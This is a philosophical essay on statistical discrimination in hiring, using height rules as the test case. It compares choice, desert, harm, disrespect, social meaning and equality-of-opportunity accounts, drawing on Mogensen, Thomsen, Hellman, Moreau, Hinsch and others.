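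Even profiling by race does not always seem wrong. During the hunt for the Beltway sniper in 2002, investigators profiled the unknown killer as white, and Mogensen observes that few people saw any significant injustice in this.

### Chosen characteristics that many people want to protect

Thomsen's main example of a chosen characteristic is a convert's religion. The convert changed her religion deliberately and says, plausibly, that she could change it again, so by any ordinary standard she is responsible for belonging to it. If an employer screens out members of that religion because of some statistic about them, her complaint seems just as good as that of a colleague who was raised in it.

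One could argue that the convert didn't choose her religion, since people can't simply decide what to believe. But Thomsen thinks that if the standard for responsibility is so strict that she isn't responsible for her religion, people are responsible for very few of their characteristics. By that standard, the smokers probably aren't responsible for smoking either, so the choice principle would no longer separate them from the short applicants.

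The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives marital status as another example, alongside religion. Most people who marry choose to. If an employer found that married staff turned down overtime more often, and so stopped interviewing married people, the fact that they could have stayed single would hardly justify the policy.

Pregnancy is often a choice as well. Clarke suggests that some judges refuse to make employers accommodate it because they think women should bear the consequences of their reproductive decisions. She points out that people apply this reasoning selectively, since the law protects people with heart disease, which also depends partly on behaviour. Lever (2016), in *Statistical Discrimination*, considers an employer who will not hire women of childbearing age because they are likely to take maternity leave. She notes that women generally get pregnant by having sex with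 men, but the men face no penalty. The employer also turns away women who cannot have children or do not want them, although the choice to have children is what supposedly justifies the policy.

In all of these cases the applicant can ask why she should have to change. Scholes says people usually judge a hiring decision by whether it has a fair basis, such as relevance to the job. Thomsen quotes the philosopher Tom Campbell, who similarly argues that what matters is whether the requirement is proper, not simply whether people can meet it. A Black applicant who loses a job because of her race would have much the same complaint if she could take Norris's imaginary treatment.

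### Repairing the principle

One way to repair the choice principle is to ask whether people had a fair chance to avoid the burden, instead of whether they chose the characteristic. Lever accepts higher premiums for inexperienced drivers, provided that most young people can still afford to drive and so gain the experience that would lower their premiums. New drivers did not choose to be new, but they can outgrow the extra charge, just as teenagers eventually become old enough to vote. This test justifies only part of the premium when a young man is charged more than an equally inexperienced young woman, because he can gain experience but cannot escape the part that depends on his sex.

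People also need to know what they are supposed to avoid. If an automated system marks someone down for a pattern that nobody can explain, that person cannot do anything about it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter calls this problem artificial immutability.

Another way to repair the argument is to consider how much a person would lose by changing the characteristic. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted something like this in 2009 when it treated immutability as a matter of degree, and a federal appeals court later contrasted "tenacious" characteristics with the length of a person's fingernails. The revised argument protects a devout believer, for whom leaving a religion would be a serious loss, but gives less protection to someone who attends services out of habit and could stop without much regret.

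A test based on how burdensome a characteristic is to change can also become an inquiry into whether the victim has tried hard enough to change it. Clarke describes how some courts have accepted weight discrimination claims against employers under disability law only where the weight had a physiological cause. In one case, Spiegel, a karate instructor, sued an employer who had told him that being fat showed he was weak and had no self-esteem. The court dismissed the claim because he had not alleged that the employer thought his weight was a symptom of a physiological disorder, an approach that gives employers more protection from such claims if they blame workers for being fat than if they think the workers are ill.

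The remaining way to repair the argument is to protect valuable choices. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in the 1990s that people need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives, and that discriminating against people who choose one of these options makes that option more burdensome than the others. This reasoning covers religion, marriage and pregnancy, and applies to half-hearted believers as well as devout ones. Norris's definition has a similar effect.

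But somebody has to decide which choices are valuable. Norris took it for granted that burglars deserve no protection, and he cannot have reached that view by asking how central burglary was to their identity. Clarke objects that appealing to identity hides these moral judgements instead of defending them. She also points out that the appeal leaves out people with characteristics they would rather not have. Many fat people would like to be thinner and do not regard their weight as an expression of who they are.

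None of the repairs gives the usual answers when it stands alone. The table shows whether profiling by each characteristic would be objectionable on each of them:

| | No fair chance to avoid or outgrow the burden | Changing would be very costly or impossible | The characteristic is a valuable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being under the voting age | No | Yes | No |
| Being a young male driver | Partly | Yes | No |
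| A convert's religion | No | Depends on the convert | Yes |
| Being married or pregnant | No | Usually | Yes |
| Being short | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice principle works better when its conditions are combined, so that profiling might be objectionable when people had no fair chance to avoid or outgrow the burden. A chance is not fair if taking it means great hardship or giving up a valuable choice. This version allows voting ages and protects converts, parents and short people. It probably comes as close to what most people think as any version of the principle can.

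The repaired principle still has exceptions in both directions. White men had no chance to avoid fitting the sniper profile, and if that was acceptable, the size of the burden and the reason for imposing it must matter too. In the other direction, an employer might reject people with three-syllable first names because of a real but unexplained correlation with productivity. (Thomsen uses syllables as an example of an arbitrary characteristic.) An applicant who doesn't care about her name could change it for a small fee. Under the repaired principle, she has no complaint, but it still seems unfair to reject her for not changing it.

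### Could short people do something about their height?

Adults can increase their height through limb-lengthening surgery. A surgeon cuts through the thigh or shin bones and fits a device that pulls the ends apart by about a millimetre a day while new bone fills the gap. Patients typically gain two or three inches after months of pain and physiotherapy. They pay tens of thousands of dollars and risk infection, nerve damage and stiff joints.

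It is hard to believe that every short applicant's complaint became weaker once surgeons could perform this operation, but that would follow if all that mattered was whether changing one's height is strictly impossible. Surgery has also made sex open to choice in principle, as Thomsen notes, and sex discrimination is no fairer as a result.

A test based on cost gives a more sensible answer. On Judge and Cable's estimate of nearly $800 an inch, three extra inches would go with about $2,400 more a year in pay. An operation that cost $75,000 in the same 2002 dollars would take about 31 years to pay for itself, even if employers rewarded added inches as much as natural ones, which they might not. If Persico and colleagues are right that height matters mainly because of what happens at 16, a man who has the operation at 30 has missed most of the benefit.

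A man who had surgery to lengthen his legs could get past an employer who refuses everyone under 175 cm. He would be no better at lifting boxes than before, and might be worse while his legs healed. A smoker who quits may become healthier and take fewer days off, so an employer who rejects smokers gives them a reason to quit, which could help both sides. A height rule gives short people a reason to have expensive surgery that doesn't help the employer.

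It would also be unreasonable to ask people to have this operation because it is painful, risky and expensive, which has little to do with identity. Many short people would accept a few extra inches if they came free and without pain, and those who would refuse may just be content as they are. Norris's definition therefore protects height less than it protects religion, unless a court considers the burden of changing a trait as well as the trait's importance.

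Suppose a safe, cheap pill added 10 cm to a person's height. It would probably weaken the complaint against a height rule more than Norris's treatment, if it existed, would weaken a complaint about race. But a short applicant who could already do the job might fairly ask why she should take a drug to get an interview. And if everyone took the pill, an employer who always rejected the shorter half of the applicants would reject the same people as before.

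Lying is much easier than surgery. A man who is 173 cm tall can enter 176 on an online form and pass the employer's screen, at least until someone measures him. It would be odd to say that this gives him control over his height in any sense that makes the rule fairer. If many applicants lied this way, the rule would mainly exclude short applicants who were honest. Clarke reports a related argument from the legal scholar Kenji Yoshino, who objects that courts slide from saying that a group can change or hide a characteristic to saying that it should. Yoshino points out that Jews can often conceal their religion, but that this doesn't make anti-Semitic laws any more legitimate.

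Profiling can therefore be wrong even when the characteristic is chosen, as religion, marriage and pregnancy show. The argument that profiling by an unchosen characteristic is sometimes not wrong is less secure, because it relies on practices such as voting ages, which people might be mistaken to accept. Mogensen, whose own principle concerns merit, thinks that profiling by ascribed characteristics is always pro tanto wrong, but that the wrong is minor and other reasons can easily outweigh it. Even if he is right, a short applicant would need to show more than a lack of choice to prove that the employer should not have used the rule.

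Choice seems to matter mainly because it can help answer a complaint that has some other basis. An able worker who loses an interview because of a group average has a complaint whether she smokes or is short. The employer can reply to the smoker that she could have avoided this, and the reply has some force if it was reasonable to expect her to quit. The short applicant has the same complaint, but it is harder to answer because the employer cannot give her that reply.

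## The argument from desert and responsibility

If a short applicant's lack of choice about her height merely strengthens her complaint, the complaint needs some other basis. That basis could be desert, because the employer judged her to be a worse worker when nothing she had done supported that judgement.

The political philosopher David Miller, in *In Defence of Desert*, bases desert on what people intentionally do. Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds because he moved his own legs and meant to win. The performance need not be morally good or benefit whoever gives the reward. A novelist can deserve the Booker Prize without having done anything for the committee. By contrast, parents who swap babysitting owe each other an evening, but neither deserves it just because of the swap.

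Claims about desert can also concern future performance. Mogensen, drawing on Miller's earlier work, explains that people may say before a match that a talented and hard-working team deserves to win, meaning that they expect it to play well enough to merit victory. Employers mostly rely on desert in this sense, because applicants have not done the job yet.

A characteristic that someone merely has cannot make them deserving in either sense. Mogensen gives the example of innate beauty, which may amaze people but does not earn the respect that an achievement does. Similarly, a basketball player may deserve praise for what he does with his height but not for being tall, and a short applicant has done nothing to deserve being denied an interview.

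An applicant profiled by height doesn't deserve to lose the job, but it doesn't follow that the employer wrongs her. An applicant who can't reach a fixed control doesn't deserve to lose the job either, and few people would blame the employer for rejecting him. Mogensen's principle is meant to separate such cases.

### Mogensen's principle

Mogensen wanted to explain why racial profiling seems wrong even when the police do it secretly. Many philosophers object to the stigma and resentment it causes, but much of that harm depends on people knowing about it. The principle he proposes, which he calls P1, applies to statistical discrimination in general. In the case of hiring, it is pro tanto wrong for an employer to treat an applicant worse than others if:

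- (a) the employer's reason includes a merit-relevant judgement about the applicant, based on a belief that she has some characteristic;
- (b) she is not responsible for having that characteristic; and
- (c) she is not responsible for the fact that the employer uses it against her.

A merit-relevant judgement is one that bears on how a person deserves to be treated in a given context. In hiring it might concern skill, and in policing, involvement in crime. Without clause (a), ordinary casting would violate the principle. A director who wants a Black actor to play Ruth Younger in *A Raisin in the Sun* turns away white actors for something they are not responsible for, but she draws no conclusion about how well they act. Mogensen denies that he added the clause just to permit such casting. Someone who guesses that a woman is probably shorter than a man has used her sex to draw a conclusion,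 but has not judged her in any sense she could resent.

Clause (b) allows us to judge people by their conduct. Airport officials may look harder at passengers who pay in cash, check no luggage and make frequent short trips to cities that supply drugs. These passengers chose to travel that way, even if they had innocent reasons.

Clause (c) deals with descriptions of suspects. Suppose a mugging victim says that her attacker was South Asian, and the police detain a South Asian man partly for that reason. They suspect him of a crime, and he is not responsible for his ethnicity. But if he is the mugger, he is responsible for their looking for a South Asian man. Nobody is individually responsible for a statistical link between race and crime, so officers who rely on a racial profile cannot use this defence.

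An innocent man who fits the description is not responsible for the search either. Mogensen allows for this by making clauses (b) and (c) depend on what the decision-maker has sufficient reason to believe, and the police may not yet be able to rule him out. This works well if the description fits two or three people nearby. But suppose the police know only that the mugger was tall and stop 50 tall men. At least 49 of them had nothing to do with the crime, so the police have excellent reason to believe that any particular one is not responsible for the search. A vague enough description is therefore much closer to a profile than Mogensen's contrast suggests.

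### Height and smoking under the principle

The table applies P1 to four uses of height and to the employer who rejects smokers.

| | (a) Merit-relevant judgement | (b) Not responsible for the characteristic | (c) Not responsible for its use | Breach of P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer rejects short applicants as less productive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police stop tall men because statistics link height with violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
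| A fairground ride excludes people under 120 cm because the restraint won't hold them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A director considers only tall actors for the part of Abraham Lincoln | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employer rejects smokers as less productive | Yes | No | Depends on what they could expect | No |

The same rule can breach P1 in one case and not in another, depending on the decision-maker's reasons. If a ride operator excludes short people because small children tend not to sit still, he is predicting how his customers will behave, and a short adult could fairly complain. Similarly, a director who casts only tall actors because she thinks they have more presence on stage is judging their talent by their height.

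An employer who rejects short applicants only because he dislikes them does not breach P1, since he makes no judgement about their merit. Mogensen does not claim that P1 covers every kind of unfairness, but anyone who relies on it will need another principle to cover taste-based discrimination.

Clause (b) exempts the employer who rejects smokers, assuming that smokers are responsible for smoking. Mogensen considers dropping this clause. A traveller who innocently matches a secret profile of drug couriers chose everything she did, but had no way of knowing how officials would interpret it. Without clause (b), P1 could also cover religious profiling, whether or not people are responsible for their religion. It would then matter whether the smoker could have expected employers to hold smoking against her. If the employer thought of his policy while reading the applications, he would be treating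 her unfairly. If he had announced it years ago, she would bear some responsibility for how he judges her, but a short applicant could not have acted on such a warning.

### When a minor wrong becomes a grave one

Mogensen thinks a breach of P1 is minor in itself, so he must explain why profiling Black Americans is so much worse than either profiling white men during the hunt for the Beltway sniper or charging a man, Frank, more than a woman, Maya, for car insurance.

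He does this with a second principle, that people have more reason to avoid an act if they can expect it to be part of a pattern of similar acts that together cause something very bad. One commuter's car makes no noticeable difference to a city's air, but thousands of cars do, so each commuter has a reason not to drive. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a large group of torturers who each turn a dial once. No single turn increases the shock enough for the victim to notice, but together the turns cause agony.

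For Black Americans, the pattern is racial oppression. Mogensen uses "oppression" to mean systematic injustice that people suffer because they belong to a socially salient group, and that keeps the group below others. The philosopher Marilyn Frye compared it to a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird. Between 1991 and 2000, New Jersey state troopers stopped Dr Elmo Randolph, a Black man, more than 50 times on his commute without ever giving him a ticket. On Mogensen's account, an insurer who charges a Black man more for being male does not contribute to racial oppression, even though this adds to his misfortunes, because race plays no part in the decision.

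The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for theories of this kind. If the pattern would continue without one person's small contribution, it is hard to see how that person can be responsible for the harm. Parfit's example is meant to answer this, since each torturer seems to act wrongly. Some philosophers doubt that many unnoticeable changes could add up to agony. Mogensen accepts that his conclusion depends on the second principle.

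The pattern is weaker for height. Tall men earn more on average, but height accounts for very little of the variation in men's wages. Height also varies continuously, so no obvious line separates short people from everyone else, and being short is seldom the kind of shared identity that Mogensen thinks makes oppression especially damaging. On his account, one employer's height rule is probably a minor wrong. It may still do considerable harm, because it can keep an applicant from a job she badly needs.

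The wrong would be more serious if many employers adopted the same rule. If every warehouse in a region rejected people under 175 cm, able short workers could not get warehouse work there, and each employer would be helping to shut them out. This outcome could be very bad even if nobody called it oppression.

Height profiling can also add to existing patterns, as when officers see more danger in a Black man's height than in a white man's. A minimum height that excludes most women is a harder case for Mogensen. He counts an injustice as part of a group's oppression only if people suffer it because they belong to the group, and the warehouse would reject a man of 165 cm as readily as a woman of the same height. Yet a rule that leaves a workplace with hardly any women looks very much like one of the barriers that Frye compares to the wires of a cage.

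Another way to take account of a group's position is to look directly at who is worse off. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) takes a consequentialist approach that gives priority to worse-off people but also considers what they deserve. On this view, rejecting a short applicant would usually be slightly worse than rejecting a tall one, because short people earn less on average through no fault of their own, but this may not hold when the short applicant is rich.

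### Luck and equality of opportunity

The choice principle is based on luck egalitarianism. Luck egalitarians such as Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen object to unchosen disadvantage even when no one has judged the person unfairly. The applicant who can't reach the control has no complaint under P1, but a luck egalitarian may still think society owes him something for his bad luck. The view also gives some support to a height tax, although a tall man who can earn only low wages has been unlucky too.

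Responsibility differs from desert when people choose badly. *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* objects to a familiar form of responsibility-based justice on which people have no claim to help if their own negligence has left their basic needs unmet. Someone who believes in desert can say that these people are responsible for their situation but do not deserve it. Similarly, a smoker may be responsible for some of her poor health, but that hardly means she deserves to be out of work.

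Segall (2012) argues in *What's so Bad about Discrimination?* that discrimination is bad when and because it undermines equality of opportunity. Segall rejects desert as the explanation, partly because open competition seems to have a value of its own. If an employer headhunts someone who deserves the job, there may still be something bad about giving nobody else the chance to apply.

The warehouse's height rule leaves able short applicants with no chance of a job that equally able tall applicants might get. Segall can object to this without asking why the employer adopted the rule, so the objection also applies to an employer who just dislikes short people. Short applicants also don't have to show that they belong to an oppressed group.

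A difficulty for Segall is that discrimination can leave opportunities equal. In the notes, Segall mentions an example from the philosopher Sophia Moreau, in which equal numbers of restaurants in a community turn away different groups of customers. Similarly, one warehouse could hire only people over 175 cm while an equally good one hired only people under 175 cm. Everyone might have the same chance of a job, but both employers would be judging able people by their height, and P1 would explain why that was wrong.

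### An egalitarian case for charging by risk

Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, argues that there is an egalitarian case for basing insurance premiums on unchosen risks, a practice luck egalitarians might be expected to oppose. The case depends on looking at what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay. In the main example, Charles has a genetic disease and David is healthier. Both would pay up to 25% more than their expected medical costs to avoid the uncertainty.

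| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
| Expected costs for the year | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most he would pay for insurance | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected costs | $1,250 | $875 |

The total gain is $2,125 under either system. Pantin argues that neither man has a greater claim to it, because insurance works only when people pool their risks, and that charging by risk divides the gain more equally. The argument assumes that people at higher risk are willing to pay more for insurance and that an extra dollar of gain is worth the same to everyone.

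It also considers the insurance policy separately from the rest of Charles's life. He pays $1,500 a year more than David because of a disease he did nothing to deserve. Pantin accepts that he may be owed help, but would rather the government provided it through taxes. That is reasonable if the government does so. Where regulating insurers is the only practical way to meet basic needs, Pantin agrees that the case against charging by risk is strong.

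The argument supports accurate prices, which group averages do not always provide. Suppose Frank drives as carefully as Maya, and each expects to cost their car insurer $600 and would pay up to $750. If the insurer charges Maya $600 but charges Frank the average for young men, say $700, she gains $150 and he gains $50. A single price of $650 would give them $100 each. Pantin's reasoning implies that the insurer should find out how Frank drives and charge him less.

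Mogensen's principle gives a different result for some kinds of insurance. The car insurer predicts that Frank will drive badly, which is a judgement about his conduct. A life insurer that charged short men more because they were prone to a hereditary disease would not be judging their conduct, so it would not breach P1, although a luck egalitarian might still object.

Pantin's argument does not support an employer's height rule, because Charles and David both get insurance and gain from it, whereas the applicants the employer rejects get nothing.

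### Talent, jobs and unequal responsibility

The philosopher Matt Cavanagh objects that people are not responsible for their intelligence either, yet employers often want to know how intelligent applicants are. If it is unfair to judge people by traits they are not responsible for, it would seem unfair to hire the cleverest applicant. Mogensen replies, following Miller, that employers want someone who will use their intelligence to solve problems, and people can deserve credit for doing that. Similarly, Miller thinks we can give Bolt his medal without asking how much of his speed came from his genes.

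This reply works better for some ways of assessing people than for others. When an applicant takes a reasoning test, the employer judges her by how well she does something. If he instead concluded from a brain scan that she would reason badly, he would be judging her by something she merely has, as he does when he relies on her height. Under P1 the scan would be unfair even if it predicted her work better than the test did. An employer may find that hard to accept, but it fits the idea that people should be able to influence how others judge them.

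A more radical critic may say that nobody is responsible for anything, because every action has causes outside the person's control. Miller's *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert* describes a substitute for desert that the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested in case this is true. Under this substitute, to say that someone deserves a reward is to say that rewarding them will encourage them and others to do similar things in future. Even this kind of desert would not justify preferring tall applicants, because nobody can respond to the preference by becoming a taller and better worker.

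Jobs may not be rewards for desert, although according to Miller most people think they should go to those who deserve them. Carey argues in *Justice in Hiring* that being the most qualified applicant does not explain why someone ought to get the job, and that justice often requires a lottery among everyone who is qualified enough. An employer might take this as permission to ignore complaints about desert and use height like any other predictor of output.

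But P1 applies to employers who compare applicants' merits. It does not require employers to hire on merit, and Mogensen thinks they can sometimes fairly choose on other grounds. Whether a judgement is merit-relevant depends on the norms of the context, so an employer who claims to want the best worker can't avoid P1 by calling his judgement a forecast.

Carey's lottery would also work for the employer with twelve suitable candidates and five interviews. If he draws names at random, each candidate has about a 42% chance of an interview. If he first drops the two short candidates, their chance falls to zero and everyone else's rises to 50%. Drawing from all twelve is just as quick, and he probably loses little by ignoring height.

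People are not equally responsible for their smoking or their weight. Pantin quotes the legal scholars Ronen Avraham, Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz, who point out that even behaviour that looks voluntary often correlates with growing up in poverty. One smoker may have started at 14 in a house where everyone smoked, and another at 30 out of curiosity. The employer sees only that both smoke and could hardly find out more without asking intrusive questions.

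Miller could reply that both smokers light their cigarettes intentionally, whatever their childhoods were like. That may be enough to make them responsible for smoking. But the employer rejects them because he expects them to work less well, and an able smoker has done nothing to deserve that judgement. Clause (b) is about whether she is responsible for the characteristic, while desert, as Miller describes it, depends on her performance. If the complaint is about desert, hers is much the same as the short applicant's, even if smoking was entirely her own choice.

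## Explanations that do not depend on choice

If the smoker and the short applicant have much the same complaint, its basis may be something other than choice or desert. Philosophers have looked for that basis in the harm discrimination does, in how the decision-maker thinks about people, and in what a decision implies about their standing. Most of them had race and sex in mind. The warehouse that rejects everyone under 175 cm is a harder test of their explanations, because the employer dislikes nobody and his statistics are accurate.

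### Harm

On the simplest account, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, measures the harm by comparing a person's actual situation with the one she would have been in without the discrimination.

This comparison gives an awkward result in the warehouse example. Without the height rule, an employer who hires 100 of 1,000 applicants at random gives about 50 of the jobs to shorter people. With the rule, all 100 jobs go to taller people, so about 50 shorter people lose a job and about 50 taller people gain one. The other 450 shorter applicants lose only a chance, since they would not have been hired anyway. If a job is worth the same to everyone, the applicants' gains and losses cancel out, and the employer's five extra able workers make the rule beneficial overall.

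A harm-based account can still condemn the rule if it gives some people's losses more weight, as Lippert-Rasmussen's does by giving priority to the worse off. Richard Arneson takes a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the employer gains as much from having an able worker instead of an unable one as a worker gains from having a job. The rule then does more harm than good only if a job counts for over 10% more when it goes to a shorter person, since 10% of 50 jobs is five. People who apply for the same warehouse work probably have similar incomes whatever their height, so the extra weight may well be less than 10%.

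Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, points out that distributive justice concerns individuals, and that group averages hide how benefits and harms are distributed within a group. He also argues that losing one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution is just. On this reasoning, a well-off short applicant has little to complain about, though she would probably disagree, since her complaint is not about being poor.

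The main objection to harm-based accounts is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who fires a woman out of sexism. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns his reason, and the firing does not worsen the position of women in general. He still seems to have wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the man has a bad character, which is different from having acted wrongly. Arneson has suggested that the man breaks a rule worth keeping, because people do less harm if they never discriminate than if they decide case by case. *Is Discrimination Harmful?* adds the case of a discriminatory killing, where it is hard to say that the dead victim is worse off without relying on controversial metaphysics.

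The firing example is less troubling for a harm-based account of height rules. The firing seems wrong because of the man's sexism, and the warehouse employer has no comparable attitude. If a short applicant never learns why the warehouse rejected her and starts a better job the next day, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged her. Harm probably matters a good deal when profiling is accurate and free of hostility, but judging from the warehouse figures, it does not seem to be enough to condemn the rule.

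### Disrespect

Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, argued in 1992 that discrimination is wrong, however small its effects, when it rests on a mistaken judgement that a person has less moral worth. An employer who expects short people to move fewer boxes makes no judgement about their moral worth. Scholes notes that Alexander considered the use of proxies benign in itself, unless it concealed hostility.

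Alexander has since given up this account, as Thomsen records in *No Disrespect*. But Alexander usefully observed that people who realise they can't defend a bias may replace it with the belief that members of the group very often have some fault that sounds like a respectable objection. For example, an employer who finds short men unimpressive may be too ready to believe a study that finds them less productive.

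*What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (Arneson 2006) develops an account that covers this employer, though within a moral framework that Arneson says he would not ultimately endorse. On this account, discrimination is wrong in itself when it comes from unwarranted hostility or prejudice. A belief is prejudiced if the person formed it in a culpably careless or biased way, even if it is true. How careful people must be depends on what is at stake, so giving Cub Scouts good-conduct badges requires less evidence than allocating scarce medical treatment. An employer who shuts out 500 people because he half remembers an article has probably not been careful enough, though one who has studied his own firm's records may have been.

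Arneson's account applies to any characteristic. Someone who turns people away out of an unjustified dislike of large earlobes wrongs them, even if nobody else shares the dislike. He also thinks physical attractiveness makes little difference to most people but a great difference to those at the extremes, because others treat very unattractive people with disdain. Height may be similar. A man of 150 cm probably meets more disdain than a man of 172 cm, but the warehouse turns both away, and not out of disdain.

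Benjamin Eidelson's version of the disrespect account sets a stricter standard for employers. He thinks people can show disrespect without any hostile belief, by failing to give someone's interests their proper weight. To respect a person as an equal, a decision-maker must try to find out what her interests are and count them as much as anyone else's, unless there is a good reason not to. If the warehouse employer adopts the rule to save himself an afternoon and never thinks about the able people he excludes, he disrespects them. He may not be disrespecting them if he considers what they will lose, works out the cost of a trial shift and finds he can't afford it.

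A ruthless employer might ignore every applicant's interests and hire tall ones because they are useful to him. Thomsen argues that the best version of the disrespect account compares how heavily a decision-maker discounts different people's interests. This employer discounts everyone's completely, so on that version he does not disrespect short applicants in particular. On a version without the comparison, he disrespects all 1,000 applicants. Either way, disrespect does not explain why the short applicants have a special complaint.

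Lippert-Rasmussen has an objection that applies to disrespect accounts more generally. In his example, animals matter as much as people, and two scientists carry out the same painful experiments on them. One scientist has good grounds for believing, wrongly, that animals matter less, while the other knows that they matter equally and goes ahead anyway. If false beliefs about moral worth made an act worse, the mistaken scientist would be acting worse, but if anything the scientist who knows the truth is. Eidelson replies that both scientists give the animals too little weight, and that the one who knows better also shows contempt.

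Thomsen thinks that differences like this may reveal something about the scientists' characters and how much blame they deserve, without making either act more wrong. The same could be true of employers, since able short applicants lose the same jobs whether the employer thought hard about the rule or adopted it without thinking.

Arneson answers this kind of argument with an example. It may be permissible to refuse to share an ice cream cone with a little brother, but wrong to refuse out of spite. Similarly, employers can be free to turn people away for many reasons but not for every reason. This is convincing for spite but less so for inattention, which may be the warehouse employer's only fault.

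### Social meaning

The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether it does so depends on how others could reasonably interpret the act, given the society's history, and not on the decision-maker's intentions or on the act's effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, firing a woman for her sex can be demeaning because employers have long used sex to treat women as less than equal. Firing someone for the number of syllables in her surname would not be. Hellman adds that only someone with power over another person can demean them, a condition that employers usually meet. (Moreau objects that a male student could demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group, although neither has power over the other.)

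If the warehouse set a minimum height, most people would probably assume it had something to do with high shelves. The same rule for bank managers would suggest that short people lack authority, which is closer to an insult. Scholes doubts that lawful statistical discrimination would count as demeaning in Hellman's sense, because it does not seem to involve a judgement about anyone's moral worth. She may be right about most lawful characteristics, but people do sometimes think less of men for being short.

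Critics of Hellman's account say that social meaning has no moral importance of its own. Suppose a tourist uses a foreign word without knowing it is a slur. If nobody minds and he could not have known, it is hard to see what he did wrong. If he hurts someone, or should have known better, the harm or the carelessness explains the wrong. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that some harms exist only because of what an act means. People need others to recognise their identity as valuable, and a demeaning decision can deprive them of that recognition. This is plausible for sex or religion, but less so for the height of a man of 174 cm, who has probably never thought of it as part of his identity.

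### Subordination, freedom and basic goods

Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people in three ways, each of which is a failure to treat them as equals. It can subordinate a group, restrict a person's deliberative freedom, or deny someone a basic good.

A subordinated group has less power than others, and people tend to disapprove of its members and take their complaints less seriously. Arrangements that look neutral but suit the dominant group make its position seem natural. Shelving built for tall men could be one such arrangement, since it makes a height rule look like common sense. But short men do not obviously have less political power than tall men, or more trouble getting people to believe them. The argument is stronger for women, most of whom the rule would exclude.

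Deliberative freedom is the freedom to make decisions, such as where to live and work, without always having to count some trait as a drawback. One warehouse's rule barely affects this freedom, but a short person who expected to face the rule everywhere would have to plan her working life around her height. Scholes suggests that an earlier version of Moreau's theory might cover height and neighbourhood but perhaps not smoking, because it depended on which traits people think should not count against anyone.

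A basic good is something a person needs to be an equal member of society and for others to see her as one. Paid work probably qualifies, but a job at one particular warehouse doesn't unless there is little other work nearby.

Some critics suspect that there is only one wrong. They argue that losing deliberative freedom or a basic good matters because it puts people in a subordinate position. Moreau argues that each of the three can occur without the others, and that these particular explanations explain more than the general idea of equality that unites them. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) questions how far her theory differs from his own, which she considers monistic, meaning that it recognises only one basic wrong. He replies that his theory has three basic elements, none of which reduces to another: welfare, priority for the worse off and desert.

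For an applicant, the problem with Moreau's account is that all three wrongs depend largely on what happens outside the warehouse. If only one employer has a height rule, it is doubtful that he wrongs her in any of these ways.

### Unreasonable burdens

Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, regards discrimination as a social practice and denies that a lone employer can commit it. If only one employer in town refuses to hire women, he may act wrongly out of prejudice or a lack of respect, but the women he rejects can easily find work elsewhere. For Hinsch, the special wrong of discrimination arises when a practice is common enough to impose unreasonable burdens. A burden is unreasonable if the benefits of the practice do not justify it when the interests of the people it disadvantages get at least equal weight.

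Suppose a short worker applies to ten warehouses and has a one-in-ten chance at each. If the decisions are independent, she has a 65% chance of at least one offer. If one warehouse adopts a height rule and nothing else changes, her chance falls to 61%. With five such warehouses it is 41%, with nine it is 10%, and with ten it is zero. The last employer to adopt the rule does her more harm than the first, even if they have the same reasons.

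Many people would say that the only sexist employer in town still discriminates. Hinsch can reply that the women this employer rejects have a good complaint about his prejudice, even if it isn't called discrimination. That reply doesn't help a short applicant whose employer is neither prejudiced nor part of a wider practice. Hinsch also doesn't object to statistical inference in itself. He considers it a universal feature of human thinking, and doesn't think a characteristic must cause good work before an employer may use it to predict good work.

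Later work gives her more support. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a selection procedure from the justice of its results. A procedure that does not discriminate can still be unfair if it exposes people to an unreasonably high risk of error. Half of the warehouse's shorter applicants can do the job, so an employer who classes them all as unsuitable is wrong about half of them. Tossing a coin for each one would be no less accurate. An employer who used a random draw would also turn away many able people, but would not have judged them unable.

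Hinsch also argues that a burden can be reasonable on average and still too heavy for some of those who bear it. For example, a poor credit rating caused by frequent house moves may do far more damage to someone with a low income than to a well-paid professional. By the same reasoning, an employer with a height rule would need to consider short applicants who have no realistic prospect of other work. Hinsch does not think philosophy can determine exactly when a burden is too heavy, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

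### Treating people as individuals

Hinsch imagines an ambitious young woman who asks a prospective employer not to judge her by her group. Many people would similarly explain the short applicant's complaint by saying that the employer failed to treat her as an individual.

Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Scholes quotes, defines treating someone as an individual as using all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not, in deciding how to treat them. This definition does not forbid an employer to use height, and it requires him to consider height if it is relevant, along with any other relevant information he can reasonably find.

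The employer with twelve suitable candidates fails this test if he drops the two short ones without looking at their applications again, because he already has information that could show them to be better than some of the others. Whether the warehouse passes depends on what information counts as reasonably available. Giving 1,000 people a trial shift may be too much to ask, but asking them about previous warehouse work would take almost no effort. An employer who asked, and weighed the answers together with height, would have treated the applicants as individuals even if he then rejected exactly the same people.

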